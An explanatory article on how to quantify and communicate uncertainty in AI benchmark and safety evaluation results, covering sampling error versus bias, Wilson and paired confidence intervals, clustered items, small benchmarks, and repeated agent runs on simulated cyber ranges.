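# Communicating uncertainty in AI capability and safety evaluations: numerical intervals and verbal caveats

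## What an evaluation result says and what readers take from it

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. Most reported numbers come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items (questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers. Some benchmarks are multiple choice; others ask for open answers, which a second model often grades against a rubric. A run is one attempt by a model at one item. Evaluators often make several runs per item because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Terminology varies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for independent testers from a body whose members are nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks itself. It notes that others call that set a benchmark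 and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole.

Developers publish many of their results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Other results appear on leaderboards, in benchmark papers and on company blogs. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results and found the reporting so inconsistent that readers often cannot compare two scores or trace a claim to its evidence. They argue that this mostly harms the people who use the results rather than those who produce them.

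Among those users, developers compare scores with the thresholds in their own safety policies, the capability levels at which they have promised stronger safeguards. Regulators treat scores as evidence, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show that their results are internally sound, that they hold outside the test and that other people can reproduce them. Buyers use scores too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests leading models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI invited comments on its draft benchmarking guidance from business decision-makers and procurement specialists as well as testers. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes an agreement for CAISI to support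 the evaluation needs of a platform through which federal agencies adopt AI. Journalists report scores to everyone else. Few of these people will look at the test items, and many will read only one sentence about the result.

### From a score to a claim

In an invented example, a developer gives a model 120 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Each question describes an experiment that went wrong, and the model has to identify the likely cause or remedy. The model answers 94 correctly, or 78.3%. Experts who took the same test averaged 75%. In the summary of the system card, the developer writes that the model "outperforms experts at troubleshooting".

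The arithmetic is correct, since 75% of 120 is 90, which puts the model four questions ahead of the average expert. Nearly everything else in the sentence is inference. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that benchmark results only look like direct measurements of capability. Treating a score as evidence of capability requires a theory of what being capable at the task means, and evaluators usually leave that theory implicit. Here readers have to supply the theory themselves, and the word "troubleshooting" makes them likely to choose a generous one.

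The 120 questions matter only as a sample of the larger population of troubleshooting questions that the developer might have asked. NIST's *New Report* on statistical models for evaluation (2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger, because a different draw of questions might have suited the model better or worse. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and a lead of four questions is small enough for this distinction to matter. The experts' 75% also depends on which questions were drawn, as well as on which experts took part and how many. An average alone does not meet the International Network's request that human baselines be statistically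 robust in their own right.

The score also depends on the prompt, the reasoning budget, whether the model had tools and whether its safeguards were on. Elicitation means choosing the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning that bring out a model's best performance. If safeguards led the model to refuse six of the questions, the scoring rule may have marked those as wrong even though the model could have answered them correctly, in which case 78.3% understates what it can do. The score can also overstate the model's ability if testers adjust their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because the prompts are then fitted to those questions. The International Network describes this as "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

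Readers can seldom check the setup. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric that Reuel and colleagues examined, the record lacked at least one basic setting that a second team would need to repeat the test. Where more than one organisation had reported the same metric, the scores diverged by more than the paper's 5% threshold in just over half the cases. Those cases may not be typical, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party. Even so, the divergence suggests that a score is not a property of the model alone, though people often quote it that way.

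Saying that the model "outperforms" the experts also assumes that it worked out the answers. If its training data contained test items or their answers, a problem called contamination, the model would have recalled some of its 94 correct answers instead. The comparison would then be unfair to the experts, who presumably had not seen the questions. Benchmark developers can lower the risk of contamination by keeping questions or answers private, but a model with internet access may still look up answers during the test.

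Answering a written question about a failed experiment is also different from fixing the experiment. The question already contains the relevant observations, whereas at the bench somebody has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to measure, and carry out the remedy by hand. The questions are a proxy task, which stands in for a real activity that the evaluator cannot test directly. Specialists discuss this gap in terms of construct validity (whether a test measures the concept it claims to measure) and external validity (whether results under test conditions carry over to real ones). In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from CAISI, Keller, Steed and Bergman give an example of a mismatch in which the claim concerns "mathematical reasoning" but the benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems.

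For some benchmarks, the mismatch cannot be assessed. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, reports the criticism that many benchmarks have no clear definition of what they are supposed to measure, so nobody can establish whether they measure it. The International Network also warns that once evaluators decide to grade automatically, they tend to drift towards whatever a machine can score easily. A machine can easily score a question with a known answer, but not an attempt to rescue an experiment.

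A reader who worries about misuse also draws a conclusion from the test about a threat actor, the person or group assumed to misuse a model, described by skill, money, time and access. The invented result compares a model working alone with experts working alone, but the danger depends on how much more a particular person can do with the model than without it. A novice might not know what to ask, or might fail to carry out correct advice. A well-funded team of specialists might already know most of the answers, or the model might save them months. A score of 94 out of 120 is compatible with all of these cases. To measure the difference a model makes, evaluators run an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who do not. Keller and colleagues still list measuring such effects in realistic biological laboratory work among the field's open questions.

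### Sampling error and bias

These doubts respond differently when an evaluator spends more money on the test. Sampling error is the chance difference between a measured score and the true value that comes from using limited items or runs. Bias is an error that pushes the score in one direction and stays the same size however many items or runs the evaluator adds. A score contains both:

measured score = true value + bias + sampling error

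Suppose that a model would answer 70% of fresh troubleshooting questions correctly, but one test question in ten leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. Its expected score is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100% = 73%. Its actual score will typically land three or four points from 73% on a test of 120 questions, and within half a point on a test of 12,000 questions with the same rate of leakage. The larger test removes most of the random variation but none of the three-point inflation from leaked questions.

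A confidence interval quantifies the scatter. It is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the sampling, a stated share of such ranges (usually 95%) contains the true value. Keller and colleagues note that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars. Even when an interval is reported, the stated share holds only if sampling is the only source of error. In the leaky test, adding items narrows the interval around 73% and makes it more likely to exclude the correct figure of 70%.

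A score can have several biases that affect it in different directions. Weak elicitation and refusals lower it while leaked questions raise it, and without further tests nobody can tell which effect is larger. Generalizing from questions to experiments introduces a different kind of bias, which doesn't require any error in the 78.3% itself. The model did answer 94 questions correctly, but the figure may be a biased estimate of another quantity, perhaps the share of failed experiments that the model would help someone rescue, which the developer has not measured.

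### Direct and indirect uncertainty

Other fields have dealt with this mixture for longer. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review in *Royal Society Open Science*, examines how statisticians, climate scientists, medical researchers, courts and intelligence agencies convey what they do not know. It distinguishes two levels of uncertainty. Direct uncertainty concerns the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and communicators can express it as a probability distribution, a confidence interval or something rougher. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the knowledge behind the claim, and communicators generally express it as a list of caveats, sometimes summarized as a rating. A caveat states in words a condition under which the result may not hold.

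A medical example in the review shows both levels. A summary of trials of immunotherapy for cancer patients gave a hazard ratio of 0.94, which corresponds to a 6% lower risk of dying in a fixed period, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.06. Beside the interval, it gave the rating "high-quality evidence", the top grade on GRADE, a four-step scale that medical reviewers use. A doctor can use the interval to judge how imprecise the estimate is, assuming the trials can be trusted, and the grade to judge whether to trust them.

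In the invented result, direct uncertainty is the doubt about 78.3% that comes from asking only 120 questions. Possible contamination, untested prompts and the artificial format are sources of indirect uncertainty. Official statisticians make much the same division, reporting sampling errors as margins of error and other errors as caveats about the quality of the sources. The division depends little on the size of the errors. As van der Bles and colleagues point out, unrepresentative samples and inaccurate answers may cause larger errors in a migration survey than sampling variation does, but they are described in words because they are harder to quantify.

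Writers usually express direct uncertainty with intervals and indirect uncertainty with caveats, but there are many exceptions. People often put direct uncertainty into words, as in "roughly 78%" or "probably better than experts". The review ranks nine ways of expressing it, from a full probability distribution down to a denial that any uncertainty exists, and the lower five are mainly verbal. Indirect uncertainty can also look numerical. A GRADE rating consists of one to four plus signs, but readers can't tell from three plus signs how many points an estimate might move.

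Analysts can sometimes turn a verbal caveat into part of a numerical interval. The review describes work by Turner and colleagues, who asked experts to judge how far flaws in particular medical studies might have biased the results, and to state those judgements as probability distributions. Adding these distributions to the ordinary confidence intervals made the intervals wider, but the result then depended on accepting the experts' judgements as numbers. An interval also needs a verbal explanation of what it covers. The interval around the 78.3% score is wider if it describes performance on all similar questions than if it describes performance on these 120 alone, and a reader who sees only the endpoints cannot tell which one the evaluator computed.

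Merging the two levels into a single label has confused the public elsewhere. The International Agency for Research on Cancer sorts substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, and its top category, "carcinogenic to humans", contains both cigarettes and processed meat. The evidence is about equally convincing for both, but cigarettes are far more dangerous, and the label does not show this. Calling a model "high risk" could mislead readers in the same way if they cannot tell whether the phrase refers to a large danger or to good evidence of a modest one.

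Both kinds of qualification also tend to appear where few people look. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced in 2017 that employment had risen by 228,000 in November, its headline mentioned no uncertainty, and the 90% confidence intervals were in separate documentation. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which journalists found scientific uncertainty difficult to convey and regularly ignored it. The most damaging case in the 2019 review is the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. The original intelligence assessments contained warnings about the limits of the evidence, and an official inquiry later found that the public version had removed them or failed to make them clear enough.

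## Confidence intervals and sample sizes for benchmark scores

Of all the doubts about a score, sampling error is the easiest to express as a number, because its size depends mostly on how many items the benchmark contains. Statisticians measure it with the standard error, which is roughly how far a score from one random sample of items typically lands from the score on an unlimited supply of them. If a model gets a fraction p of n items right, then

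standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that answers 83 of 100 items correctly has a standard error of √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 76% to 90%. The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which averages of many independent results tend to follow. ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, gives an interval of 74% to 89% for the same result in its post *What information should AI evaluators share?*. ISED does not name its method, but the Wilson interval has the same endpoints.

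The textbook method calculates the standard error as if 83% were the true accuracy. Wilson's method, which dates from 1927, goes through the possible true accuracies and keeps each one that would put 83% within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that belongs to that candidate. If the true accuracy were 75%, the standard error would be 4.3 points and 83% would lie 1.8 standard errors away, so 75% stays in. If it were 90%, the standard error would be only 3 points and 83% would lie 2.3 standard errors away, so 90% drops out. The textbook interval gets both of these cases the other way round. Solving for the endpoints, with z = 1.96, gives

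Wilson interval = (p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

In the invented troubleshooting test, the model got 94 of 120 questions right, for which the formula gives an interval of 70% to 85%. The experts' average of 75% is well inside that interval, so the score alone does not support the claim that the model "outperforms" the experts.

Because n sits under a square root, an evaluator who wants an interval half as wide needs four times as many items. At an accuracy of 83%:

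| Items | Standard error (points) | Width of 95% Wilson interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 | 14.7 |
| 400 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| 1,600 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

### Which items the interval covers

ISED describes its interval as the range of scores to expect if someone repeated the test with a different set of similar questions. This is slightly wrong, because the repeat would have its own sampling error, and its score would fall inside the first interval only about five times in six. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this reading as a common mistake. But ISED does make clear that the interval is meant to describe performance on similar questions, not only the 100 tested.

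Many reports leave the target unstated. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST report numbered AI 800-3, drew the distinction between benchmark accuracy (on these fixed items) and generalized accuracy (on all similar items). The two need different error formulas, because a score depends both on the draw of items and on how the model happens to answer on each run. Between-item variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs across items, and within-item variance measures how much its results on a single item vary between runs, averaged over the items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper that brought much of the standard advice on this subject into AI evaluation, gives the variance of the mean score for n items with K runs each:

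variance of the mean = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

The standard error of generalized accuracy is the square root of this variance. For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the between-item term disappears and the variance is within-item variance / (K × n).

Suppose that the model with 83% has a between-item variance of 0.091 and a within-item variance of 0.050. For items marked right or wrong, the two always add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.141 here. A single run per item therefore reveals only the total, and the evaluator needs repeated runs to find the split. With 100 items, the standard errors are:

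| Runs per item | Generalized accuracy (points) | Benchmark accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 0 |

An evaluator who runs each of 100 items ten times could correctly report a 95% interval of 82% to 84% or one of 77% to 89%. The narrow interval is for benchmark accuracy, which is how the model does on those 100 items, and the wide one is for generalized accuracy, which is how it would do on others like them. The evaluator has to state which accuracy the reported interval covers. Evaluators sometimes mistakenly treat the 1,000 answers as 1,000 independent items. This gives a standard error of 1.2 points, which is too small for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. Miller warns against pooling answers this way.

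Sometimes the goal is to measure success on a fixed set of items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving theory test with published questions and a set of important unsolved problems. Most claims about capability or danger instead concern similar items, since people who misuse a model won't take their questions from the benchmark. The wider interval, however, assumes that the items are a random draw from a larger population, which Miller calls hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Benchmark authors write the items they can think of and may discard those that models answer easily, so the interval at best covers the items that the same authors might have produced by the same process.

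Some evaluators try to remove run-to-run variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero the model nearly always gives the same answer, so the within-item variance almost vanishes. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false item correctly is spread evenly across items from one third to 1, for an average accuracy of 67%. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each item either always right or always wrong, and the accuracy rises to 75%. The between-item variance also rises about fivefold, and extra runs cannot reduce it.

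NIST compared the methods by testing 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the methods produced similar accuracies but different intervals. The simple method, which divides the standard deviation of the item scores by √n, gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were much too wide, the same error as using 3.8 points where 2.2 is enough. For generalized accuracy, the simple method was valid, but averaging several runs per item gave narrower intervals, and a generalized linear mixed model gave the narrowest.

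A mixed model of this kind estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Its extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as the shape of that distribution, and NIST claims the advantage only for well-specified statistical models. The difficulty estimates are also useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned, so either humans and AI models find different questions hard or the labels are unreliable.

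NIST also used its mixed models to split the variance on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks where a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, results varied little from run to run but a lot between questions. On a task about spotting invalid arguments, results varied more between runs of the same question and less between questions. Two tasks with the same score can therefore need different test designs. Repeated runs would improve precision much more on the argument task than on the table task, which mainly needs more questions.

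### Comparing two scores

ISED compares the model with 83 correct answers to one with 87 and says that, because their intervals overlap, there might be no statistical reason to think either is better. The Wilson interval for 87 out of 100 is 79% to 92%, so the two overlap heavily. ISED's conclusion holds for these scores, but overlap is a poor way to reach it. An evaluator can instead calculate an interval for the difference between the scores and check whether it includes zero.

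If the two models had answered separate sets of 100 items, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 5.0 points. The 95% interval for the second model's four-point lead would then run from about −6 to +14.

When both models answer the same items, the evaluator can compare them item by item. On most items the difference is zero, because both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 items, only the second model is right on seven (a difference of +1) and only the first is right on three (−1). The variance of the difference per item is then 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.098, which makes the standard error 3.1 points and the interval about −2 to +10. This paired interval still includes zero, but it is well over a third narrower than the unpaired one and requires no extra testing. Pairing helps because the models tend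 to get the same items wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 26 items and pairing would not narrow the interval.

Pairing also makes repeated runs more useful. In the earlier example, ten runs per item barely improved the estimate of generalized accuracy, because differences between items dominated. Subtracting one model's results from another's removes much of that variation. Wang analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that run-to-run variation usually made up most of what remained. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models with one run each can detect a difference of about 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

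Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two models are equal, even when the models answered different items. If both scores have a standard error of 3.5 points, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are about 14 points apart. But the difference becomes statistically significant at about 10 points, because independent errors partly cancel, making the standard error of the difference smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. A 12-point lead would therefore be significant even though the intervals overlap.

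*Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on surveys of maternal and child health, explains that if two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, but that the intervals can also overlap when the difference is significant. In the simulations of the ecology paper *Contrasting Diversity Values*, 84% intervals worked best for judging significance by overlap. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when two 95% intervals only just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, so a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the models were equally good.

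An interval for the difference that includes zero does not show equality either. The paired interval of −2 to +10 is compatible with both no difference and a ten-point lead. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which compares language models on money-laundering data, reports seven intervals for the difference between two prompting methods on one of its two datasets. All seven include zero, and the paper warns that they do not establish equivalence. To claim equivalence, an evaluator would have to choose in advance the largest difference that does not matter and then show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

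The same paper notes that its 95% figure applies to each comparison separately. A leaderboard of 22 models has 231 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, separate tests at the 5% level would still produce about a dozen false differences on average.

The formula for the difference also works in reverse, to find how many items a comparison needs. Miller gives a version for the usual convention, in which the test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d and a 5% chance of a false alarm:

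n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference per item / d²

With the variance of 0.098 from the paired example, reliably detecting a four-point lead takes about 480 items, compared with roughly 1,250 items per model without pairing. In Miller's example, which has slightly more variance, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 items, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. When the number of items is fixed, running each item several times can partly make up for having too few. In another of his examples, the smallest difference a 198-item benchmark can detect is 13.2 points with one run per item and 7.5 points with ten.

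### Items that come in groups

All of these formulas assume that a model's results on different items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may contain the same problem in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of the questions about it, so a test with many questions about few passages has a smaller effective sample size than its number of questions.

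Miller borrowed the remedy, clustered standard errors, from the social sciences. For every pair of items in the same group, the evaluator subtracts the overall average from each item's score and multiplies the two differences. The evaluator then divides the sum of these products by n² and adds the result to the square of the ordinary standard error. If the model tends to get items in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Suppose the 100 items in the running example came from 20 passages with five questions each. If results on questions about the same passage were unrelated, the standard error would stay at 3.8 points. If the model always got all five right or all five wrong, the benchmark would be only as informative as 20 independent items, and the standard error would be 8.4 points.

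The correction was large on some benchmarks. Miller found that, for Anthropic's models, the corrected standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, DROP was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with only about three questions per passage. The size of the correction depends on how many items share a group and how strongly their scores are correlated, so evaluators have to calculate it from the results. Miller concluded that the intervals Meta had published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow because they left out this correction.

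### Small benchmarks

Expert-written items are expensive. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), CUAD, a benchmark of 510 annotated legal contracts, cost an estimated $2 million. The paper argues that demanding benchmarks increasingly have only tens or hundreds of items, and that the textbook confidence interval is unreliable at that size. That interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent measurements approximately follow a normal distribution. How many measurements are needed depends on the case, and the paper deliberately doesn't name a cut-off.

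They tested the methods on simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the textbook 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time, and less often at smaller sizes. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short. Wilson intervals stayed close to their stated level, as did simple Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with a starting assumption about the accuracy.

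For a score of 83 out of 100, switching between the textbook and Wilson formulas moves the endpoints by only a point or so, far less than switching between the two kinds of accuracy does. The choice of formula matters much more for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20, the textbook standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. The textbook interval also shrinks to a single point for scores of zero, which are common in tests for dangerous capabilities. Bowyer and colleagues found textbook intervals with zero width on a real 20-item benchmark of tool use, and others that extended above 100%.

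Paired comparisons can fail at sample sizes that sound adequate, because only the items on which the models disagree count. Suppose the model with 87 got everything right that the other did, plus four more items. If the two models were equally good, four disagreements would all favour the same model one time in eight, but the textbook formula gives an interval from just above 0 to about +8, which looks significant. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods for paired and clustered results on small benchmarks, because in their simulations the other methods fell well short of their stated coverage.

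Hierarchical models can also improve estimates based on few items. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents one such framework from the UK AI Security Institute, for evaluations that may have fewer than 20 data points. These models use partial pooling, in which the estimate for one group of items also uses results from related groups. Suppose a model gets 5 of 10 items right in one subject, with a standard error of 16 points, while its accuracy in related subjects averages 80% with a spread of 8 points. Weighting each source by its precision gives an estimate of 74% for the small subject. If the same 50% had come from 1,000 items, the estimate would be 51%, because the subject's own results would outweigh the rest.

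Whether this is an improvement depends on how alike the subjects really are. Partial pooling protects an evaluator from overreacting to a fluke in a small sample, but it would also pull down the estimate for a subject in which a model is exceptionally strong, which in a safety evaluation could be the dangerous subject. In response to the general worry about subjective assumptions, Luettgau and colleagues say that their method makes the assumptions explicit, so other researchers can criticize them.

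The framework also shows that two valid definitions of "overall" can give different scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding items and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items. Averaging all the items together gives about 78%, which is closer to the reasoning score because there were more reasoning items. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance as midway between the two domain scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

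Luettgau and colleagues are particularly concerned with safety thresholds. They ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% dangerous when a policy calls for action above 25%. A model that got 25 out of 100 correct has a Wilson interval of 18% to 34%, so its true score could be on either side of the threshold. The researchers would compare the whole interval with the threshold. Their rule for comparing two models is less convincing. It treats the models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model that got 15 out of 20 has a Wilson interval of 53% to 89%, which contains the interval of a model that got 8,300 out of 10,000, but the first model might still be 30 points worse.

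Their third application was GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps. On most tasks, the models succeeded on every run or failed on every run. Nearly all the variance was therefore between tasks, so more runs of the same tasks add little to an estimate of generalized accuracy. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses related statistical models to study how the number of runs affects estimates, and reports that estimates from five runs per task closely follow those from 80.

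### Error bars without labels

Most readers meet these calculations as a thin line on a chart. With ten runs on each of the 100 items, that line could extend any of the following distances either side of 83%:

| What the bar shows | Half-length (points) |
|---|---|
| One standard error, benchmark accuracy | 0.7 |
| 95% interval, benchmark accuracy | 1.4 |
| One standard error, generalized accuracy | 3.1 |
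| 95% interval, generalized accuracy | 6.1 |

All four bars come from the same results, but the longest is almost nine times as long as the shortest. Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, complains that AI developers usually plot one standard error and often fail to label it. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but people tend to read it as nearly certain to contain it. He found that Scale AI labelled the bars on its full leaderboard only as a "range". Anthropic wrote that it had computed its bars by "bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals. The phrase suggests that the bars reflect variation between runs on fixed problems, but few readers would work that out. The only report he found with clearly labelled 95% intervals came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents.

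The conference-style checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) instructs authors to state what variability their error bars capture and whether the bars show standard deviations or standard errors. *AMLworld-Compact* goes further by stating what its intervals leave out. The intervals treat the five runs of each model as fixed, so they exclude uncertainty about how future runs would turn out.

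Intervals like the one for 83 out of 100 also commonly leave out uncertainty from the wording of the prompt and the choice of grader. Another reasonable choice of either might have changed the score. When a second AI model does the grading, its leniency affects every item, so adding items does not average the effect out. In a benchmark with a single grader, that leniency acts as a bias. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found in simulations that intervals that ignore such choices contain the true value less often as the number of items grows.

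Evaluators can correct for this by varying the prompts and graders and adding the variance from each to the formula, divided by the number tried. The size of these variances differs between benchmarks. On 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance to differences between three AI graders and under 0.5% to prompt wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a grader, differences between items were the largest source of variance, and prompt wording accounted for 2.7%. For AILuminate, he estimated that using three prompts and three graders would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and repeated runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

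## Repeated agent runs and time horizons

Evaluators can easily repeat a short question many times, but an AI agent may work on a single task for hours, which limits them to a few runs on a few tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one such task, a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, across about 20 machines. AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

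AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts and the earlier one in three of ten, but the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 31% to 83% for the newer checkpoint and 11% to 60% for the earlier one. Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives p ≈ 0.37. This means that if the nine successes were divided at random among the twenty attempts, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. These attempts alone are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack.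 AISI also had evidence from Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control systems, which the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had finished before.

Miller's formula implies that an evaluator would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. A full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with two earlier Anthropic models, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so 40 attempts would cost about $3,400 per checkpoint at those prices. A government institute could probably afford that, but testers are also short of time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days for its pre-release tests.

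Evaluators can get more information from each attempt by counting the steps completed. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But ten attempts do not give 320 independent results, because an agent that gets stuck on an early step never reaches the later ones.

AISI's chart of these averages shades the range around each line from the worst attempt to the best. This band looks like a confidence interval, which usually narrows with more attempts, but the band can only widen. For some models, AISI made 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and only 5 up to 100 million. A band can therefore be narrow just because it covers few attempts.

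The largest gap in the evidence is that it comes from a single range. The interval from 11% to 60% therefore describes only benchmark accuracy, and even a thousand attempts would not show how the model does on other networks. AISI has so few ranges that it treats comparisons between models on them as weaker evidence than comparisons on its short cyber tasks.

AISI also explains that the range is an easier target than many real networks because it has no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off a security alert. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of" attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had gained access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, so AISI did not conclude that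 the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### Once, reliably or within k attempts

One genuine success is enough to show that Mythos Preview can finish the attack. When the newer checkpoint finished both ranges, The Decoder, a technology news site, ran a headline calling it the first model to clear all of AISI's cyberattack simulations. The headline is true in that the model has completed each simulation at least once. But the model failed four of ten attempts at one range and seven of ten at the other, and a reader could easily take the headline to mean that it succeeds every time.

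Showing that an agent is reliable takes far more runs. Ten successes in ten attempts give a Wilson interval with a lower bound of 72%, and the lower bound reaches 95% only after 73 successes without a failure.

An attacker who can retry may not need a reliable model. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

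chance of success in all k attempts = p^k

For the 3-of-10 result, the estimate and the two ends of its interval give:

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 5 | Success in all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 44% | 0.002% |
| 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 99% | 8% |

The middle column is more relevant to someone worried about misuse, and the last column to someone who wants to give an agent routine work. The model looks dangerous in the middle column and useless for routine work in the last, even though both columns describe the same ten attempts.

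The independence assumption is most plausible for fresh attempts at the same simulated network. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders or teach the attacker something useful for the next one.

The formula also goes wrong when p is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its average is 50%, and the formula gives a 99.9% chance of solving a randomly chosen task within ten attempts. The real chance would be about 67%, because retrying does not help with the tasks it always fails.

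Two agents with the same average can therefore pose different problems for a user. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University point out that users can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but not one whose failures move from task to task. The comment draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 models with five runs per task. The paper divides reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally.

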